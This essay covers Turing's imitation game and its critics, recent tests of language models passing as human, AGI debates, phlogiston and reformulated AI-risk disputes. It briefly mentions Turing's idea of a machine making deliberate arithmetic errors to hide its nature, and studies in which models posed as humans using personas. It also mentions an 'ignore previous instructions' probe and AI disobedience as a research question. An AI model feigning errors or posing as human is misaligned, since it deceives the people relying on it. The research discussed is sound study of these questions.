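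Typing hides voices and appearances, which Turing considered irrelevant to thinking, but still lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In his examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing does not mention the mistake there, but later writes that a machine would make arithmetic errors on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

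A machine might also think in a way so unlike a person's that it failed the game. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it would not matter if some machine succeeded. He therefore treated success as good evidence of thinking, but did not treat failure as evidence against it. So he was not defining "think" as "do well at the game", though people often suppose he was.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He called the original question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without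 expecting to be contradicted".

The second prediction fits poorly with his opening, in which he refused to answer the question by looking at how people use words. Perhaps he thought that usage could end the dispute without settling it, which in McMullin's terms would be abandonment rather than resolution.

Turing admitted that opinions would differ about the substitution, and he spent much of the paper on objections. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people avoid the problem by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine explains why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and he doubted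 that Jefferson would dismiss such answers. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but thought his own question could be answered without solving the mystery.

### Carnap and Strawson

In the same year, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a general account of explication, his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. Two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can still agree that the thermometer reads 19 degrees. Carnap held that an explication can be better or worse, but not true or false. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, though the match can be loose. It should also be exact, help scientists state general laws, and be as simple as these aims allow.

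Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. He argued that someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and a scientific replacement leaves the puzzle unsolved. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but worse at any particular one than a tool made for it.

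Temperature is a good explication because thermometer readings mostly match what we feel on our skin, and physicists can explain the exceptions. For example, metal feels colder than wood in the same room because it draws heat from the hand faster. Whether Turing's question is equally good depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know if a program can replace someone who answers customers' messages could learn a lot from the imitation game. Someone who wonders whether the program has experiences would have the same complaint as Strawson.

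### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies. Programmers would write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. The machine would find one that begins with the messages exchanged so far and send the next line. It would seem as intelligent as the people who wrote the lines, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

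One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If an interrogator can choose from a million sensible messages at each turn, the machine needs a million replies for the first turn, a trillion for the second and 10⁶⁰ for the tenth, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice, since he needed only to show that intelligence and good conversation are different.

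Block's example refutes the definition of intelligence as the ability to converse, but it is a much weaker objection to treating the test as evidence of intelligence. The philosopher James Moor had already defended the test as evidence in 1976. The computer Turing predicted could store 10⁹ binary digits, far too few for Block's list, so it would have to work out most of its replies another way.

### Searle's room

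John Searle's 1980 thought experiment applies to every program, however it works. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to send back answers that a native speaker might have written. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

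Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. But this assumes that the English-speaking man would know if the system in his head understood Chinese, and the critics deny that he would.

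Others suggest connecting the program to cameras and mechanical arms, so that its word for "hamburger" has some link to hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera signals would only give the man additional symbols he didn't understand. Some critics repeat Turing's answer to Jefferson, that people have only behavior to go on when they judge that someone else understands. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it.

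The argument depends heavily on a feeling that nothing in the room could understand, and the story makes this feeling hard to trust. One of the language models described below contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. A man doing its arithmetic by hand, at one operation per second, would need more than 25,000 years to produce a single short word. The picture of a man leafing through a rule book is therefore a poor guide to what such a system could or couldn't do, although this doesn't show that the model understands anything.

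Chalmers's test shows that this dispute is partly verbal. If both sides avoid the word "understand", they agree on how good the answers are and that the man knows no Chinese. People who meant by "understanding" only the ability to use and explain Chinese words have nothing left to argue about. Searle would still deny that the system has a mind, so for him the dispute continues.

### Passing the test

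In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 33 percent of the judges at a contest that it was human, and the organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Correio Braziliense's *Máquinas já 'pensam' como humanos?* (2026) explains that this was controversial because the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English. The philosopher Markus Pantsar says this was unfair, because the program's failings looked like those of a teenager with limited English.

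The pass mark was also doubtful. The organizers took the 30 percent figure from Turing's first prediction, but that was a forecast of what programmers would achieve by 2000. His question was whether the machine could mislead the interrogator as often as a man could.

Large language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text, have done much better. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for real people. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a more controlled experiment in which GPT-4 passed 54 percent of the time and people 67 percent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, passed as human 22 percent of the time in both studies.

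In these games each interrogator talked to only one witness, so an interrogator who called every witness human would have passed every machine. Turing's version has two witnesses and makes the interrogator choose which one is human. In that version, interrogators had detected earlier language models more than 90 percent of the time.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used two witnesses, a person and a program. The interrogator chatted with both side by side on a split screen and then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen first circulated the results in 2025.

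Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator, with some background information. Others were also told to play a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, served as controls, to check that interrogators could recognize a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the program as the human:

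| Program | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if interrogators did not do significantly better than chance. This standard is lenient when there are few games. LLaMa 3.1 without a persona met it with the Prolific group by winning 33 of 70 games. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much stronger, because its win rate was significantly above 50 percent in both groups. Strictly speaking, interrogators could still tell it from a person, but they usually got wrong which one was human. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73 percent of the time.

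Turing's first prediction came true about a quarter of a century late. Interrogators were right 64 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 even when it had no persona, which is below the 70 percent maximum he predicted, although the students taken separately were right slightly more than 70 percent of the time. LLaMa 3.1 also needs thousands of times as much storage as he expected.

Longer conversations did not change the outcome. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when another 205 participants played for fifteen minutes, interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa 3.1 in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent.

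The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent. They often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing mistake. The few who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right more often. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but are less able to figure out for themselves how to do so.

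Researchers have also extended the method beyond conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) used more than 72,000 tests to compare 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including describing pictures and estimating colors.

### Arguing about general intelligence

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Two of the four authors are philosophers, and the others work in computer science and linguistics.

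They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability across many fields. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* summarizes their argument that general intelligence does not require perfection, every possible skill, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability, since people do not meet such standards either. Current models hold conversations, pass university examinations, write programs and earn gold-medal scores in mathematics competitions. Revolutionary scientific discoveries would be stronger evidence, but very few people make them.

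They also answer the claim that models have no picture of the world by arguing that a model can predict what happens if somebody drops a glass or a pillow on a tiled floor. They answer the claim that intelligence needs a body by arguing that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. They complain that critics retreat after each success by a model and predict failure at the next step.

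The article also cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of researchers thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce human-level AI. This is evidence of disagreement, but the researchers were judging a method of reaching that goal, not the systems that appeared a year later.

Critics replied in the same journal within weeks, including in a letter titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Some critics also reject the comparison between people and models as two black boxes known only by their outputs. They argue that engineers built the models and know they trained them to predict text, whereas the idea of intelligence comes from human beings. This is a fair reason to look inside the models, but knowing what engineers trained a model to do does not explain how the model does it.

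*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects more to the question than to the answer, and points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if the two were the same. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) doubts that it is still useful to ask whether models only fill gaps between their training examples or can go beyond them. The commenter prefers questions that researchers can investigate by intervening inside a model, such as whether it uses a particular procedure or represents how the world works. This would reframe the dispute again, from what a system can do to how it does it.

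### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

AGI has several definitions. ARC Prize, an organization that publishes tests of AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition concerns how well a system learns, while Chen and colleagues focus mainly on how much it can already do, so a system could meet one definition and fail the other.

ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model achieved a best score of 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra reached 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and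 condensed long conversations.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an ARC Prize member calling the model a "meaningful step change". ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. But ARC Prize did not dismiss the higher score. Under the conditions that produced it, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

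It is not obvious which score is right. Taking away the model's train of thought between moves seems odd, since people keep theirs, but ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions and thinks an AGI should manage with its own notes. The definition of AGI does not specify whether the surrounding software is part of the system. Turing's test has the same gap, since GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games without a persona and 73 percent with one that people wrote for it. A substitute question has a definite answer only after someone settles such details, and people can then argue about those instead.

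### Whether the substitute did its job

If Turing meant his question to end the argument about whether machines can think, it failed. Jones and Bergen, who report the clearest pass, say their results raise doubts about how well the test measures intelligence. The complaint that critics keep changing the standard is partly justified, but it does not apply to Block and Searle, who published their objections more than forty years before GPT-4.5 passed.

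Carnap's conditions help show where Turing's test fails. The test is fairly exact and has led to a great deal of research, but it is weak on similarity to the original concept, because a program can win by making small talk and typing mistakes, which is not what people usually mean by thinking. Turing could hardly have known this in 1950, when no computer could play. Researchers learned it by running the test, so the substitute question was useful in that respect.

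The test also shows whether a program can pass for a person online, which has become an important question in its own right. Cameron Jones calls it a game about lying and warns that people should be less confident that a stranger they meet online is human. Pantsar argues that deception is not the core of intelligence. He has proposed placing a system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, and later finding out what the members thought of it. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) also calls for a new benchmark. Any replacement will need a clearer purpose than testing for "thinking" to avoid the same trouble.

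Turing's second prediction has partly come true. People now casually say that a model is "thinking" about a problem, and some companies use the word for a mode in which the model works longer before it answers. But anyone who seriously claims that a model thinks can still expect to be contradicted, as Chen and colleagues were.

Einstein's question replaced the one about the ether because it covered nearly everything physicists had wanted from the old one. "Can machines think?" combined questions about what machines can do, how they do it and whether they experience anything. Turing's game addresses the first, and researchers can investigate the second by experimenting on a model's internals. Nobody has a generally accepted test for the third, and a program that learned from human writing could describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any.

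## When it is reasonable to drop a question

Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think because he considered it too vague to discuss. Other researchers have dropped questions because they could not answer them or preferred to work on something else. Any of these can be a good reason to drop a question, but the question may still have an answer, and a field sometimes gives up useful knowledge by dropping it.

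### The argument for moving on

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers have limited time and money, so work on one question takes them away from others.
2. Every theory describes only part of the world, and researchers' interests change.
3. For some questions, nobody can foresee any evidence that would decide between the answers.

Researchers can therefore reasonably drop a question when they expect to learn more from another one. Dropping it for this reason does not imply that the question was meaningless or that time spent on it was wasted. Biologists who argued over how often a cause operates, for example, learned a good deal about when it can operate.

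The philosopher K. Brad Wray defends the second premise in *Discarded theories* (2019), arguing that scientists build a theory for certain purposes and leave out whatever those purposes do not require. Early modern astronomers wanted to predict where the planets would appear, so they ignored the planets' colors and, for a long time, their masses. Mass became important when Newton tried to explain motion on Earth and in the heavens by the same laws. Some questions also disappear as theories change. Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there are exactly six planets, a question no astronomer now regards as a scientific problem.

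Wray tries to explain why scientists discard successful theories, which he thinks is often a sign that science is healthy. His account also helps to explain why they lose interest in questions. But a change of interest is not in itself a good reason to drop a question. It was reasonable to drop Kepler's question because it rested on a wrong count of the planets, whereas other questions go out of fashion because funding runs out.

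The third premise depends on a forecast, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. In 1823 Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas wrote that their failure to isolate the coloring matter of blood made them almost certain that nobody would ever find it. About forty years later, other scientists had isolated and studied the substance, hemoglobin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Prevost and Dumas could sensibly have turned to other work, since their methods were failing, but they were wrong to predict that everyone else's would fail too. Leaving a question for now requires much less evidence than calling it unanswerable.

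In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan argued that scientists should judge a theory by how many important problems it solves, minus the difficulties it creates, without asking whether it is true. A problem that nobody has solved counts little against any theory and becomes a serious weakness only when a rival theory solves it. On this view, researchers lose little by dropping a question on which every side is stuck.

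Laudan also accepted that progress can involve losses. Suppose an old theory solves ten problems and a new one solves fifteen, including only eight of the original ten, and all the problems are equally important. Other things being equal, Laudan would call the change progress. But problems are seldom equally important, and people who worked on the two that the new theory leaves unsolved will probably give them more weight than anyone else does.

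In his 1909 lecture *The Influence of Darwinism on Philosophy*, the American philosopher John Dewey claimed that intellectual progress usually comes from abandoning a question together with both of the answers it allows. "We do not solve them: we get over them," he said of such questions. His main example was whether design or chance explains the living world. Darwin could not believe that the universe as a whole was due to chance, or that its details were designed, and he concluded that the question was insoluble.

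Dewey pointed out that a question can be insoluble because it is too hard for human intelligence or because it rests on assumptions that make it meaningless. He thought the question of design versus chance was meaningless, because people can study only the particular changes that produce a thing and the consequences that follow. Darwin had already answered part of that question by showing how organisms can come to fit their surroundings without a designer, which probably made the rest much easier to drop. Researchers can drop a meaningless question for good, but one that is too hard may become easier, and somebody who is tired of a question may not be the best judge of which kind it is.

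### What chemists lost with phlogiston

Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who adopt a new framework can lose an explanation that the old one gave. Sometimes they also stop asking the question it answered. Descartes and his followers had tried to explain what causes gravity. Newton's theory succeeded without such an explanation, and most physicists stopped looking for one until Einstein provided it in general relativity.

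Kuhn's best example comes from chemistry. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that burning or rusting materials release a substance called phlogiston, and that all metals contain it. This explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning and rusting materials instead take up oxygen. In his theory, metals were elements, with no common ingredient to make them all shiny and malleable. Chemists largely stopped asking about the resemblance until the twentieth century, when physicists explained it by the electrons that move freely through a metal.

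Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) that Lavoisier's theory had more failures than most accounts mention. Lavoisier thought the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns well without oxygen gas because it contains oxygen in solid form. He also thought all acids contain oxygen, but muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, does not.

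In 1774 the Swedish chemist Carl Scheele treated muriatic acid with a manganese mineral and obtained a yellow-green gas. He concluded that the acid had lost phlogiston, while Lavoisier's followers thought it had gained oxygen. In modern terms the acid is HCl and the gas is chlorine, so Scheele was right that the acid had lost something, which was hydrogen. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, notes that several prominent defenders of phlogiston later identified it with hydrogen. Chemists who dismissed all work on phlogiston would have discarded a better account of chlorine than Lavoisier's.

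Chang concluded in a 2012 book that scientists should deliberately maintain several systems in the same field. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, summarizes Chang's reasons: nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, different systems suit different tasks, and rivals can use each other's results, as Lavoisier used those of Joseph Priestley, a leading defender of phlogiston.

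Kusch doubts that chemists made a mistake in dropping phlogiston. He argues that there was no single phlogiston system to preserve, since its defenders disagreed about what phlogiston was and where to find it. He also thinks chemists had strong reasons to change sides, including good reasons to trust Lavoisier's work. Richard Kirwan, who developed perhaps the best version of the phlogiston theory in the late 1780s, gave it up in 1791, mainly because he knew of no clear experiment in which carbon dioxide formed as his theory required. Hricko takes a middle position. He thinks it was rational to drop phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it, because rationality sometimes permits more than one choice.

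*Lost in Innovation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on Chang and claims that Lavoisier's followers delayed the understanding of energy and electrons in chemistry by decades. That claim is very speculative. Physicists did not identify the electron until 1897, and phlogiston's defenders had no obvious way to find it sooner.

Victor Boantza and Ofer Gal explain in *The Absolute Existence of Phlogiston* that phlogiston's defenders saw Lavoisier's reliance on weighing as a threat to chemistry's own way of understanding substances and their qualities. The defenders had a point, even though Kusch seems right that the evidence favored oxygen. Chemists had good reason to replace the phlogiston theory, but that was no reason to stop asking why metals are alike.

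### When a leading scientist dies

People may also avoid a question because of who dominates the field, as some physicists found when they tried to work on the foundations of quantum mechanics. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for a similar effect in the ordinary work of the life sciences.

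They identified 452 eminent scientists who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They then took the papers each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, a program found articles on closely related topics, ignoring citations and collaborations, and these articles formed a subfield. For example, the program found 72 articles related to a 1998 paper from the biologist Ira Herskowitz's laboratory on how yeast forms spores.

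This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist, which Azoulay and colleagues compared with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Output was already falling in both groups by the time of the death, so they compared the change in output between the groups. They excluded the eminent scientists' own papers so that the loss of those papers would not count as a fall in the subfield's output.

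| Authors | Change in papers after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| The scientist's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% |

The total rose because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers. If a subfield would otherwise have produced 100 papers, 11 by collaborators and 89 by others, these estimates imply about 9 by collaborators and 97 by others. But the overall increase is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

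Most of the growth came from people new to the subfield. They worked on its central topics but relied more on ideas from outside it, and their papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent.

Few of the dead scientists had been able to keep these people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge somebody so eminent. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation record, but only by about 4 percent after other deaths, which supports this explanation. Collaborators may also have kept some newcomers away, because growth tended to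 be weaker where those collaborators held influential positions.

These comparisons are only correlations, and the results may differ in fields where people work alone or depend on expensive equipment. The newcomers also did not publish more in total, because their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Most important, Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, grants and citations, and did not check whether the dead scientists had been wrong about anything. The new papers did not generally overturn earlier work. The study is good evidence that an eminent person can discourage others from entering a subject, but it does not show how often this keeps a field from reaching the right answer.

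### What an outsider can infer from silence

Suppose experts once argued over whether A or B is true and have since stopped. The side with more supporters at the end was not necessarily right. The experts' silence is evidence for A only to the extent that it would be more likely if A were true than if B were true.

Say the outsider starts with even odds. If A is true, the dispute has a 0.6 chance of fading, perhaps because the critics run out of objections. If B is true, the chance is 0.3. The probability of A, given that the dispute has faded, is then

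(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67.

Out of 200 such disputes, A would be true in 100, and 60 of those would fade. B would be true in the other 100, and 30 of those would fade. A would therefore be true in 60 of the 90 faded disputes.

If the dispute is equally likely to fade whether or not A is true, the outsider's belief in A should stay at 0.5. This could happen if funding ended or a new technique drew researchers to another subject. It could also happen if a prominent supporter of A discouraged critics however good their case was, so silence is weaker evidence in a field with a dominant figure.

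Outsiders usually don't know why a dispute faded. Suppose they start with a belief of 0.5 in A and give equal weight to two explanations. In the first, the chance that the dispute would fade as it did is 0.6 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. In the second, it is 0.45 whichever is true. The average chances are then 0.525 if A is true and 0.375 if B is true. Although the outcome may look like a consensus, it should raise their belief in A only to 0.525/0.9, or about 0.58.

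The reasons opponents give for changing sides are usually better evidence than their silence. Kirwan stated what his theory lacked, so other chemists could check whether he was right. If he had simply stopped writing about phlogiston, outsiders would have learned much less, since he might have been tired or busy with something else.

### Four tests for a replacement question

Researchers have no standard test for whether it is reasonable to replace one question with another. The following four are a synthesis drawn from the historical cases:

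1. Does the new question keep what the parties cared about?
2. Can both sides accept its wording?
3. Could evidence answer it?
4. Has somebody stated what it leaves out?

Heritability does well on the third test but poorly on the first, because many people who argued about nature and nurture wanted to know how easily a trait can be changed. A question that fails the first test may still be worth studying, but researchers should treat it as an additional question, because answering it will not settle the old dispute.

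The second test is meant to rule out wording that decides the dispute in advance. Followers of Descartes and of Leibniz could both accept questions about how long a moving body takes to stop and how far it travels before stopping. D'Alembert was less neutral when he dismissed the rest of the dispute.

For the third test, researchers should be able to say roughly what they would measure and how each possible result would affect their views. It is not enough that somebody can imagine a decisive experiment. A question that fails the test now may pass later, as the one about the color of blood did.

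The fourth test is the easiest to pass, because it takes only a few sentences. Turing passed it by saying that his game left the mystery of consciousness aside. It is also the only one of the four that still applies when researchers drop a question without replacing it. Chemists after Lavoisier could have noted in their textbooks that the new theory did not explain why metals are alike. A student reading that in 1850 would have known the question existed, even though they could not have answered it.

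## Whether disputes about AI risk will be reformulated rather than resolved

People have argued about the dangers of AI for about two decades, and few have changed sides. But in each of the four disputes below, researchers have started working on a newer question alongside the old one.

| Dispute | Original question | Newer question |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Will one AI suddenly outstrip everyone else? | How much does each advance in AI speed up the next? |
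| Present harms or extinction | Which should people worry about? | Which systems and effects does each side mean, and does one worry crowd out the other? |
| Whether or when | Will AI cause a catastrophe? | By what date, and what would people see first? |
| Disobedience | Would AI systems act against their instructions? | Why do they, how often, and with how much harm? |

On the four tests for a replacement question, the newer questions vary a good deal.

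### Sudden or gradual takeoff

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this idea on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might go from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many groups to advance together, because they could buy or copy each other's improvements. He also thought machines might eventually make the economy grow far faster, so the two disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

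In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow AI takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, about six times the world economy's current rate of about 3 percent, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast. The definition makes the question of speed exact, but observation would answer it only when the change was well under way.

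Yudkowsky restated his side of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he identified the main issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into something AI companies could measure.

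People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself, as most technologies do. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. In self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up without any more people or computers. In an intelligence explosion, strictly defined, capabilities become infinite in a finite time. If improvements get harder to find, machines able to design better machines may not be enough for an explosion, as I. J. Good assumed they would be.

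Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration combines three effects. Suppose that algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes about 1 percent less computing. Let *a* be the percentage by which this directly raises the speed of further improvement, and *b* the percentage by which it raises the models' capabilities. Let *c* be the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in capabilities speeds up further improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if

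*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, then *a* + *bc* is 0.8. When algorithms have become 10 percent more efficient, researchers add new efficiency only about 8 percent faster than before. The additions grow more slowly than the total, so percentage growth slows down. If *c* rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and researchers add efficiency about 11 percent faster, so percentage growth speeds up even without more researchers or computers.

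Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figures using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on this scale made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so over ten points productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9 percent and by about 4 at 15 percent. They call this a rough calculation, and they think the actual figure has been rising.

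They also list reasons the loop might weaken. AI may be unable to do the parts of research that need good judgment about what to try. Researchers may run short of computers for experiments, or of training data.

Other measures are easier to collect but less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI doing a larger share of the work does not show that each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

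Anthropic's safety policy has used a different threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Suppose capabilities had been rising by 10 points a year, then began rising by 20 and stayed at that rate. This would cross the threshold, but it would not be self-sustaining acceleration because the pace rose only once. A company could announce the doubling, and skeptics could still correctly deny that an explosion had begun.

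Both sides of the old dispute can accept the new wording, since Yudkowsky's optimism about returns and Hanson's doubts can both be claims about the same sum, and evidence could clearly bear on those claims. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) abandons the original question more openly, setting aside whether an intelligence explosion is imminent to investigate what formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to build on each other.

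The measured version preserves the least of what the parties cared about. Two of the nine economists who wrote the paper explain in a note for METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, that they want to forecast how capable AI will be. That was one of Hanson and Yudkowsky's concerns, but an index of the best models cannot show whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. Cunningham and colleagues do state another limit, that AI could rapidly improve at making algorithms more efficient without improving much at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

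### Present harms or existential risk

An existential risk from AI is the possibility that it will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this and a *Washington Post* article that dismissed the danger as purely hypothetical. Some researchers disagree, holding that extinction would matter so much more than any present harm that preventing even a small chance of it should come first.

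Three years before the editorial, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) had argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the usual labels for the two camps mix up four choices. Researchers may study present AI or much more advanced AI, and its immediate effects or its distant ones. They may prefer problems that are well understood or problems that are speculative, and they may or may not give priority to the most extreme outcomes. For example, a program that wrongly refuses loans to people in one district uses current technology, but if it prevents families from buying homes, the effects could last for generations. A field with only two camps may neglect this problem because it is near-term by one measure and long-term by another.

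The labels also lead people to argue against views that their opponents don't hold. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and useful it is to work on the problem today.

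Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect the camps. She describes a decisive hypothesis, in which an extremely powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, and an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms, such as misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken a society's institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. If she is right, people who work on present harms may also be reducing existential risk.

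Kasirzadeh's hypothesis usefully corrects the idea that a catastrophe must be sudden. It is less successful at reconciling the two camps, because it explains the importance of present harms in the terms of the camp worried about catastrophe. Someone can oppose a biased hiring program because it treats applicants unfairly without believing that it might help end civilization, and may resent the suggestion that this is what makes it serious. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a researcher would have to know how much damage a society can absorb, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to others.

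Critics had said that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and this claim was much easier to test than other parts of the dispute. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. In the first experiment, they then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were or how much those outcomes would matter. The third covered all three questions.

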